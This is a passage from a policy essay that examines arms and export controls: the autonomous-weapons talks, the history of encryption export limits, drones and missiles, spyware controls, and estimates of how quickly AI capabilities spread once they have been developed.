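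At the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority at first backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. Head Topics reports that the United States suggested five years of talks and that France sought a compromise with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the presence of observers such as the European Union.

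Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the majority made concessions during the final night. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" whose legal status was left open. At about 2 a.m. the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected, and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

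Several countries besides Russia had reservations about a binding treaty. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the *Guardian*, reports diplomats as saying that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States was also reluctant to accept a binding treaty, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, all of which are developing such weapons, had argued for a non-binding agreement. According to the same report, European and NATO countries, Ukraine, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, so some governments may have preferred a weaker text but been willing to accept a stronger one.

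The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and the countries most able to build autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty on them.

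### What acting early adds

An example shows why a state might sign an early ban and later abandon it. Suppose a weapon has a 20% chance of proving worth 50 to a state and an 80% chance of proving worthless, while a ban is worth 15 because it also restrains rivals. Before anyone knows the outcome, the weapon is worth 10 on average, less than the ban, so the state signs. The state will want to leave if the weapon proves to be worth 50, and if it proves worthless, the ban will hold but prevent very little. Something like this happened with aerial bombing between 1899 and 1907, except that the ban expired under Crozier's time limit, so governments did not have to withdraw.

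For highly valued weapons, acting early seems to have made little difference to the outcome. Governments tried to restrict bombing before aircraft could do much of it, and submarines when navies already had them, but neither limit survived in war. Scharre and Lamberth also summarise work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who finds a mixed record for attempts to regulate new weapons. States have little need to act early against a weapon that none of them wants.

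Banning a weapon early probably matters most when the weapon has modest value. Watts finds that weapons tend to be hard to regulate once armed forces have built them into their operations. The US Army found its rifle-mounted laser useful enough to develop, and might have found it much harder to give up ten years later. This argument rests largely on one case, and there is no way to test how a later ban would have fared.

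Acting early can also help if it prevents people from discovering how useful a technology is. Few people have a reason to make a mirror bacterium, so its supposed benefits may remain untested if funders refuse to support the work. The 1899 ban could not prevent people from discovering the usefulness of aircraft, because inventors went on improving them for transport and sport. Civilian companies are likewise improving AI, regardless of what diplomats decide about weapons.

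The laser protocol suggests that negotiators seeking limits on autonomous weapons could look for the kinds that armies could most easily do without. Armies fighting under heavy jamming are unlikely to give up drones that can find a tank. They might give up machines that hunt individual people, or ones whose behaviour their own commanders cannot predict, if other armies did the same. The group of experts has two years, until 2028, to propose such limits, and armies will be learning what the weapons can do during that time.

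## Recognising when controls have failed

A government that controls a technology has to keep judging whether the control is still worth having. This is difficult because controls seldom fail all at once. A rule may delay some buyers for years after others have found a way round it. Officials also see every sale they refuse, but few of the sales that foreign companies make instead.

### Encryption

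Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its users were almost all governments and armed forces. Then IBM engineers developed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, stood to lose much of what it could read. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recount that the government first sought legal control over research and publication. When that failed, it relied on export controls. (Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography and a prominent opponent of the controls.)

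US law classed encryption as a munition, so a company usually needed a State Department licence for each foreign customer. From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for the 56-bit keys of DES. Longer keys put almost no extra burden on the user, so customers saw little reason to accept short ones.

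The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study Congress had requested, found that the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to watch and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would intercept less in the long run whatever they did, so this was a policy of delay.

A published algorithm has no bottleneck because it is only a list of steps that anyone with a computer can carry out. A programmer with a full description of a cipher can write a working version, whereas someone who wants enriched uranium needs a plant as well as a description of one. Copies of the program are free and perfect, and a disk holding it looks like any other disk. Publication does not weaken a good cipher either, because its security depends on the secrecy of the key, not of the method.

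For a time the controls still worked, mainly by keeping strong encryption out of the programs that most people already used. The National Research Council noted that over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and that very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. People could download separate encryption programs, but these were inconvenient, and companies were reluctant to rely on software that no established firm supported.

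This was also the best part of the security agencies' case. They did not need to keep encryption from everyone, because most people never change what comes with their software. Even weak encryption would have hindered the NSA if it had become common. According to Diffie and Landau, interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, and it cannot sort messages it cannot read. Louis Freeh, the FBI director, told the Senate in *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997) that uncrackable encryption was one of the hardest problems facing law enforcement, and he wanted a system for managing keys. Supporters of such a system conceded that some criminals would use other products, but expected many to use whatever was standard.

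It is hard to tell how much the controls achieved. Much of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted in 1996, but the National Research Council pointed out that few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy it at any strength. This comparison probably understates the effect of the controls, because many companies sold the weak export version to everyone rather than make a stronger one for Americans. But the major powers used their own ciphers, which were unbreakable in practice and which export rules could not affect.

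### How the encryption limits gave way

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. By then MIT Press had published the program as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it.

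The export rules treated books and disks differently, which was hard to defend. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by an advocacy group that favours strong encryption, describes how the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn send a cryptography textbook abroad but not a disk with the same code. A judge dismissed his challenge in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that publishing code was free speech, and he won in two courts. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to hear the case again, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The lawsuits therefore never settled whether the controls were constitutional, but they gave the government a reason to change the rules before a higher court could strike them down.

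In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip as a substitute for denial. It would give the public strong encryption that the government could still unlock. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how it worked. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Agents who had tapped the line could get the two halves, decrypt the block and then decrypt the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid block.

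Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit code. Only 65,536 codes were possible, so a user could try false blocks until one passed. The callers would then have the strong encryption, but the agents would find nothing useful in the block.

The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper had a more basic problem, which critics had raised at once. Criminals and foreign customers had little reason to buy a device that the government had announced it could unlock. Only AT&T made a full product based on the chip, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000, and the government had promised to buy many of them. The administration spent several more years asking companies to make keys recoverable in return for easier exports.

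The number of foreign suppliers grew during those years. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. A group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them or how good they were. When the National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals from an earlier version of the survey, it found a British product that accepted a single-character key, but it had no reason to think that similar American products were better on average.

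Brokat, a German firm, sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a report in which US government advisers said that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier and by then had half of the European market for internet banking. The controls were helping a foreign competitor remove the one real bottleneck, which was the American lead in finished products.

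The controls also left some people less secure. A multinational company told the National Research Council that intruders had apparently copied papers and computer files at its support office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules made encryption hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site. To avoid trouble with the rules, another firm removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the features for checking users' identity, which were exempt.

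The government relaxed its controls in steps. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that a machine costing under $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in less than three days. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that September, but customers already wanted 128 bits. In September 1999 the administration announced that key length would no longer restrict exports of most products, and it published the new rules on 14 January 2000.

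By then 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, had sponsored a bill to do much the same. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the end of the key-recovery policy mainly to industry's argument that the policy would hold back American technology companies abroad. Diffie and Landau give more weight to the internet, to software that volunteers in many countries wrote and shared freely, and to the armed forces' wish to buy ordinary commercial products with good security. These explanations are compatible, since industry's argument was strong largely because the internet had created so many customers.

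The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the encryption controls that remained: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The government had given up trying to restrict sales to individuals and ordinary businesses, but it kept some control over sales to the buyers that mattered most to the NSA.

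Diffie and Landau opposed export controls on encryption, yet they judge that the controls prevented its widespread use for about forty of their fifty years. That makes the policy one of the more successful delays in this field. The economic cost of its last decade is less certain. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but that was a forecast, and the government dropped most of the controls before the five years were up. They have firmer evidence of technical damage. Some programs kept the weak "export-grade" option long after anyone needed it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force vulnerable browsers and websites to use it and then break the encryption within hours.

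### Missiles and the 500-kilogram line

Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It is a voluntary arrangement among exporters, without inspectors or penalties. Members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any complete system that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. For smaller systems and many components, members only have to require a licence and can approve sales case by case.

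CNAS's *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017) found that the Missile Technology Control Regime had slowed the spread of long-range ballistic missiles but had struggled with cruise missiles. One success was the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with help from European companies and money from the Middle East. Argentina abandoned it in the early 1990s under American pressure and as suppliers became harder to find. But North Korea, which never joined the regime, sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Like nuclear export controls, the regime therefore did more to limit the number of countries that got long-range missiles than to limit the most determined buyers.

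Ballistic missiles were easier to control because few civilian products use similar technology. Only a handful of countries launch satellites, and the engines, guidance and heat shields of a long-range missile need specialised industry. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the resemblance between missiles and space rockets was an obstacle to inspection, but space launch never gave thousands of ordinary companies a reason to make rocket engines.

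The founders included drones because most drones of the 1980s were short-range surveillance aircraft or targets for testing missiles. They could not have known that large drones would become reusable aircraft that circle for a day and fire small, accurate weapons. Such a drone is dangerous even with a payload much lighter than a nuclear warhead, so the 500-kilogram threshold did not separate more dangerous drones from less dangerous ones.

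### Armed drones

The United States was slow to sell armed drones, even to friendly countries. Only Britain had received any when Kreps considered, in *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, whether the United States should sell more. She thought armed drones would make governments more willing to use force because they put no pilot at risk. The United States had used drones for about 98% of its estimated 465 targeted killings outside battlefields since November 2002.

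Kreps did not believe the spread of armed drones was inevitable. Advanced models needed satellite communications and complicated engineering that most countries lacked. A Russian prototype had crashed on take-off in 2010, and France and Italy had bought unarmed American drones because they could not make their own. Only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had produced advanced armed drones without outside help. She concluded that this was "not a story of rampant armed drone proliferation".

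Her description was accurate when she wrote it, but it included an early sign of trouble. Israel, China and Iran were outside the missile regime, although Israel said it followed the rules. Kreps proposed a separate agreement on armed drones that would include such countries. She also warned that lighter drones would fall below the 500-kilogram threshold, and noted that an American manufacturer had already designed a smaller Predator for export to the United Arab Emirates.

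China became the main alternative supplier of armed drones during the 2010s. It sold them to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Nigeria and others, including some that had failed to get them from the United States. The Chinese aircraft were cheaper but not always good, and Jordan put its own up for sale in 2019 after only a few years. Even the poor ones could carry missiles, though, and buyers did not have to accept American conditions on how they used them.

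Turkey is a more awkward case for the regime because it is a member. After failing to get armed drones from the United States, it developed the Bayraktar TB2. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, far below the threshold, so Turkey could export it with only an ordinary licence. Early versions were controlled by radio from the ground instead of by satellite, which limited their range but avoided one of the main difficulties Kreps had identified. Azerbaijan used the TB2 to great effect against Armenian forces in 2020, and Ukraine used it against Russian columns in 2022. Its maker says it has sold the aircraft to more than 30 countries.

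Iran took a different approach with the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that crashes into its target. Its standard warhead weighs around 50 kilograms, a tenth of the threshold, but the drone can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. Russia began firing them at Ukraine in 2022 and then built a factory to make its own version. In some months of 2025, Russia launched more than 5,000 long-range drones, including decoys. Most outside estimates of the Shahed-136's cost are in the tens of thousands of dollars, compared with a million or more for many cruise missiles.

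The cheapest armed drones are made outside the arms industry. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Ukrainian and Russian workshops now build small attack drones from commercial motors, cameras and batteries for a few hundred dollars each, and Ukraine alone made well over a million in 2024. Chinese companies make most of the parts, which still creates a partial bottleneck. China has restricted exports of some of these parts since 2023, but both armies have continued to get what they need.

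Before 2011, probably only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. By the early 2020s, published tallies listed about 40 countries. These tallies mostly cover larger military aircraft, and a count that covered quadcopters armed with grenades would include most armies that have fought recently and many armed groups. Counting who has armed drones has therefore become less useful than asking which kind of drone a country or group can get.

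Kreps's technical argument has held up for the most advanced drones, since few countries make anything like the American Reaper. It was a poor guide to the wider spread of drones because most buyers needed only a fixed capability, such as finding and hitting a vehicle, which cheaper machines soon provided. A forecast based on the difficulty of copying the best system will be too reassuring if buyers can manage with much less.

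The United States responded by loosening its own rules. In July 2020, after other members had not agreed to amend the regime, it announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they fell below the threshold, which removed the presumption against selling the Reaper. In September 2025 it decided to review large drones as it reviews crewed military aircraft, which the regime does not cover. Americans who favoured loosening the rules argued that refusals had only given sales and influence to China. That seems right for several buyers in the Middle East, but the earlier restraint was not necessarily useless. China would probably have entered the market anyway, and some countries may have waited longer because the best drones were unavailable.

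The reinterpretations also set a bad precedent for weapons other than drones. If the United States can decide alone that a category no longer applies, Russia or another member can do the same for a cruise missile. Little has replaced control of the smaller drones except jamming, nets, guns, interceptors and the unfinished talks on autonomous weapons.

### Hacking tools

As more messages became unreadable in transit, police and intelligence agencies had more reason to break into the phones and computers at either end. Companies began selling them software to do this, and by the early 2010s researchers had found it on the devices of journalists and dissidents. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty exporting countries that share lists of arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control this software. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022)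 describes the aim as keeping it from governments that would use it to spy on their own citizens or launch cyberattacks.

The drafters defined "intrusion software" broadly as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver and command this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Controlling the software itself would have made every infected laptop an illegal export when its owner crossed a border.

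Security researchers objected most to the control on knowledge. To show a company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often has to explain how to exploit it, and the company or a colleague may be in another country. The US Commerce Department's proposed version of the rules, in 2015, used the sweeping term "cybersecurity items". Companies warned that they might need licences to share information about attacks even with their own foreign staff. Nelson adds that the rules threatened "bug bounty" programmes, in which companies pay outsiders, often abroad, to report flaws.

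The rule fell hardest on people trying to repair flaws. A spyware company with a few dozen government customers can afford a lawyer to apply for licences, and a criminal would not apply. But a researcher who finds a flaw and wants to warn a foreign software company the next day cannot wait for a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discuss fuzzers, programs that feed a system huge numbers of faulty inputs to find its weaknesses. Fuzzers have long been better than any person at some kinds of search, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

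The United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the controls. It made little progress in 2016, but in December 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rules took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The controls remain, but because of the researchers' objections they are narrower and do much less harm to defenders.

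It is less clear that the controls restrained the spyware trade. Spyware companies rarely had to smuggle anything, because governments approved their sales. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked documents revealed the company's customers. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but uses similar control lists, and its defence ministry licensed exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus software was later found on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in several countries. Export controls leave the decision to the exporting government, which may want the business or good relations with the buyer.

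Later measures have therefore concentrated on the companies and their customers. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or that foreign governments had misused. In 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks with other states and companies that produced a voluntary code of practice for governments in April 2025. WhatsApp sued NSO for attacking its users, and in 2025 a US court ordered NSO to stop targeting the service.

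These measures have a better chance than controls on code because a spyware company needs investors, paying governments and a steady supply of undiscovered flaws, none of which it can copy for free. But the measures depend on governments refusing a tool they find useful. In 2025 the US immigration agency revived a suspended contract with Paragon, another spyware company. Anyone who can find flaws cheaply, perhaps with AI, also has less need for a commercial supplier.

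### Reading the signs

The warning signs appeared in a different order in each case. For encryption, civilian demand came first, as banks and companies began linking their computers, and foreign products followed. For armed drones, the first sign was suppliers outside the regime, who appeared several years before small drones became cheap enough for anyone to buy. For hacking tools, the first sign was the burden on defenders, which researchers pointed out before the American rules existed. Protest from an organised industry seems to have brought the quickest correction. The Wassenaar members amended their rule within about three years of the American proposal, whereas the United States took about seven years after the first surveys of foreign products in 1993 to lift controls on most encryption.

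A control can still work after a supplier appears outside the rules, if that supplier cannot serve everyone who wants the product. A. Q. Khan sold centrifuges and North Korea sold missiles, yet controls on both technologies continued to slow some buyers. Khan offered a troublesome design to a few governments, which then had to build an industry around it. By contrast, a foreign encryption program could serve a million users as easily as one.

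Falling cost is a stronger sign, provided officials track the price of a fixed capability. The price of the best American drone gave no indication that a machine costing a few hundred dollars would soon be able to destroy a tank.

Civilian demand can make a control a mistake even while it works. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous users, and stopping one does as much good as depriving 100 legitimate users of the technology does harm. If the control stops 600 dangerous users and deprives 20,000 legitimate ones, it does three times as much good as harm. If it later deprives 500,000 legitimate users, it does more harm than good, even if it now stops all 1,000 dangerous ones. Something like this probably happened to encryption in the 1990s. The limits still had some effect, but online commerce had greatly increased the number of people who needed protection.

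Looking at who applies for licences can help officials recognise when a control has failed. If most applicants are banks, researchers and manufacturers, while the intended targets use foreign products or make their own, the control mainly burdens defenders. Officials can find out who applies from their own files, but they can only guess how many dangerous users they have stopped.

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they treat the encryption controls as a warning. They are right that an algorithm offers no physical chokepoint. But the encryption controls and the limits on drones both weakened over many years, which gave governments time to change course, though they used little of it.

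American law gave officials little encouragement to recognise when export controls on encryption had failed. According to the National Research Council, the Commerce Department had to review its list of dual-use goods periodically and consider whether foreign companies sold something equivalent. Neither requirement applied to the munitions list, where most strong encryption stayed until 1996. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list that year, his order exempted it from the requirement to consider foreign equivalents.

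## Estimating how long AI capabilities can be withheld

American export controls delayed the spread of encryption for decades, but nobody could say in advance how long they would last. For AI models, researchers have measured how fast costs fall and how soon rivals catch up, which makes a rough estimate possible. That estimate depends on what a government wants to withhold.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes the frontier from a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while a fixed capability gets cheaper. The frontier matters to a government worried about a rival power's best models, and a fixed capability matters to one worried about terrorists.

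Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the enrichment required, kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She thinks this is roughly what happens with AI, where a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

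She therefore wants governments to use the adaptation buffer to build defences. They can lengthen it by delaying wide release or by recognising earlier that a capability is coming. For example, if testers foresee a dangerous capability six months before a model's release, and anyone can download an equivalent model seven months after the release, the buffer is 13 months, although developers withheld the capability for only seven of them.

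### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI can become more concentrated and more widespread at the same time. Chips get cheaper, and better algorithms need less computing power (compute) to train a model of a given quality. As a result, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same money buys a better model (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had earlier described both effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

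When a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual all benefit from the same improvements, the large company is still the first to train a model with a new capability. The smaller firm follows, and eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the large company has a much better model. Its lead may even have grown, because the largest developers have also raised their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

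A company's lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest company can hardly do better than a student. Where there is no ceiling, the leading company has a better capability than others do, but this does not help it keep last year's capability from them. The better capability may or may not be a defence against their use of the older one.

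### A formula for the delay

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs C today, that the cost falls by a factor of r every year, and that someone who wants it can spend B. After t years the cost is C divided by r to the power t. The capability becomes affordable when this equals B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r).

If C is $100 million, the top of the range reported for GPT-4, and a small group can spend $100,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. That takes 6.3 years if the cost falls threefold each year, 3.9 years if it falls sixfold, and 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold. The table gives the delay for other budgets.

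| Budget | 3x a year | 6x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| $100,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| $10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

A higher starting cost adds relatively little delay. If the capability cost ten times as much to begin with, the delay would grow by 1.3 years at the sixfold rate and by about seven months at the sixtyfold rate. The delay depends more on the rate itself, which nobody knows well.

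### How fast the cost falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which measured only the first and largest stage of training. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. The paper then treated a model's capability as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms.

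The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way but at different sizes. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by e to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six.

Ho and colleagues' result depends heavily on which Llama family they used. The three families implied yearly savings of 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1x to 50x. The small group in the example would wait 1.8 years at 50x and forever at 1x. The central estimate rose to 9x when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

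The sixtyfold figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traced the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of capability. The 60x is an average that used the author's subjective weights, and the median was 16x. The author forecast about 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would fall between 2x and 200x. The small group's delay would be ten years at 2x and 16 months at 200x.

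In one respect, MIRI's method is better for estimating how long capabilities can be withheld, because someone trying to catch up will look for the cheapest way to do it, and the leading companies don't. But later models may be better prepared for the tests than for real work, which would make progress look faster than it is. Some cheap models may also have been trained on the outputs of expensive ones, a saving that Ho and colleagues tried to exclude. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the sixfold estimate, agreed in a discussion of MIRI's post that 3x is too low for catching up. A planner could reasonably use 6x to 20x, which means the small group would take between 2.3 and 3.9 years to catch up, and should also consider what happens if the true figure is outside that range.

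All three rates are for compute, not dollars. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' performance per dollar has doubled roughly every two years, and including this would cut the 3.9 years to 3.2. But the actual prices they cite fell more slowly. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or a little under fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its cost two years earlier, or about threefold a year. The first example is a narrow task and the second is a company's claim about its own product, so neither is a good guide to today's models.

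The formula also leaves out staff, data and failed attempts. Training a large model takes skilled engineers, and a group with $100,000 may not have any. Such a group probably wouldn't train its own model, but if it did, its wait would be longer than the table's estimate.

### How far behind open models are

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. Suppose a company with $10 million reaches the capability after 1.3 years and publishes its weights. The group with $100,000 then has the capability after 1.3 years instead of 3.9. A theft or leak could shorten the wait further, to a few days after training ends. The formula therefore gives the delay only if no release, leak or sale happens first. If one does, the delay ends for everyone at that point.

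Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the average lag at three months. Epoch AI measures the lag on an index that combines many tests. In the May analysis, the gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

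Britain's AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. It therefore lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from 16 October 2026 that puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

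These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found the gap narrowing, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly between its two estimates. Epoch's October figure for hacking is also at the long end of AISI's range. The two organisations used different tests.

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference between the public and private results may be because outside companies hosted the open models badly during the private tests.

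*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the level open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach today's best. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

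AI progress can be uneven. According to AISI, two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The time open developers took to match earlier closed models is therefore weak evidence of how long they will take to match these two. Companies may also have a model for months before announcing it, in which case counting from its release understates how long they withheld the capability.

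The measured lags are much shorter than most delays in the table because the companies that publish open models have far more than $100,000. At the sixfold rate, a follower able to spend between a third and a little over half of the original cost would lag by four to seven months. Some followers seem to have needed less. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that training it took about an eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5, whereas a sixfold yearly decline would have cut the requirement by only a little over half in that time. This is weak evidence because it covers only one pair of models, and Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. OpenAI also had no particular reason to reach that score as cheaply as possible.

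Once a model is available to download, the main limit on its use is the cost of running it. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In August 2025, Epoch had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

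A government should therefore expect to withhold most new capabilities for months, not years, as long as well-funded companies keep publishing their models' weights. If those companies chose to stop, the delay would move back towards the years shown in the table, at least for groups that cannot buy or steal a model.

### Three ways to withhold AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. It calls for governments to control advanced chips, companies to protect model weights, and developers to build restrictions into publicly available models.

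Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. On this point they are closer to Toner than her criticism suggests, since she presents their plan as an attempt to prevent access indefinitely. They still disagree about how much effort should go into denying access and how intrusive the measures should be.

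### Chips

Under the plan, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and would have to tell the authorities about every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and confirm that owners had disposed of old chips. A chip can also estimate its own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. It could shut down if it was in the wrong country, or stop working unless its maker regularly renewed its permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

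Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, mainly to hold back China, not terrorists. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with slightly slower chips that fell within the limits. The government banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 too, but reversed the decision in July and then arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%. The Commerce Department began to consider licences for it case by case in January 2026.

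The policy is difficult to judge because it changed direction several times in just over three years, and smuggling makes it harder still. The research group CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

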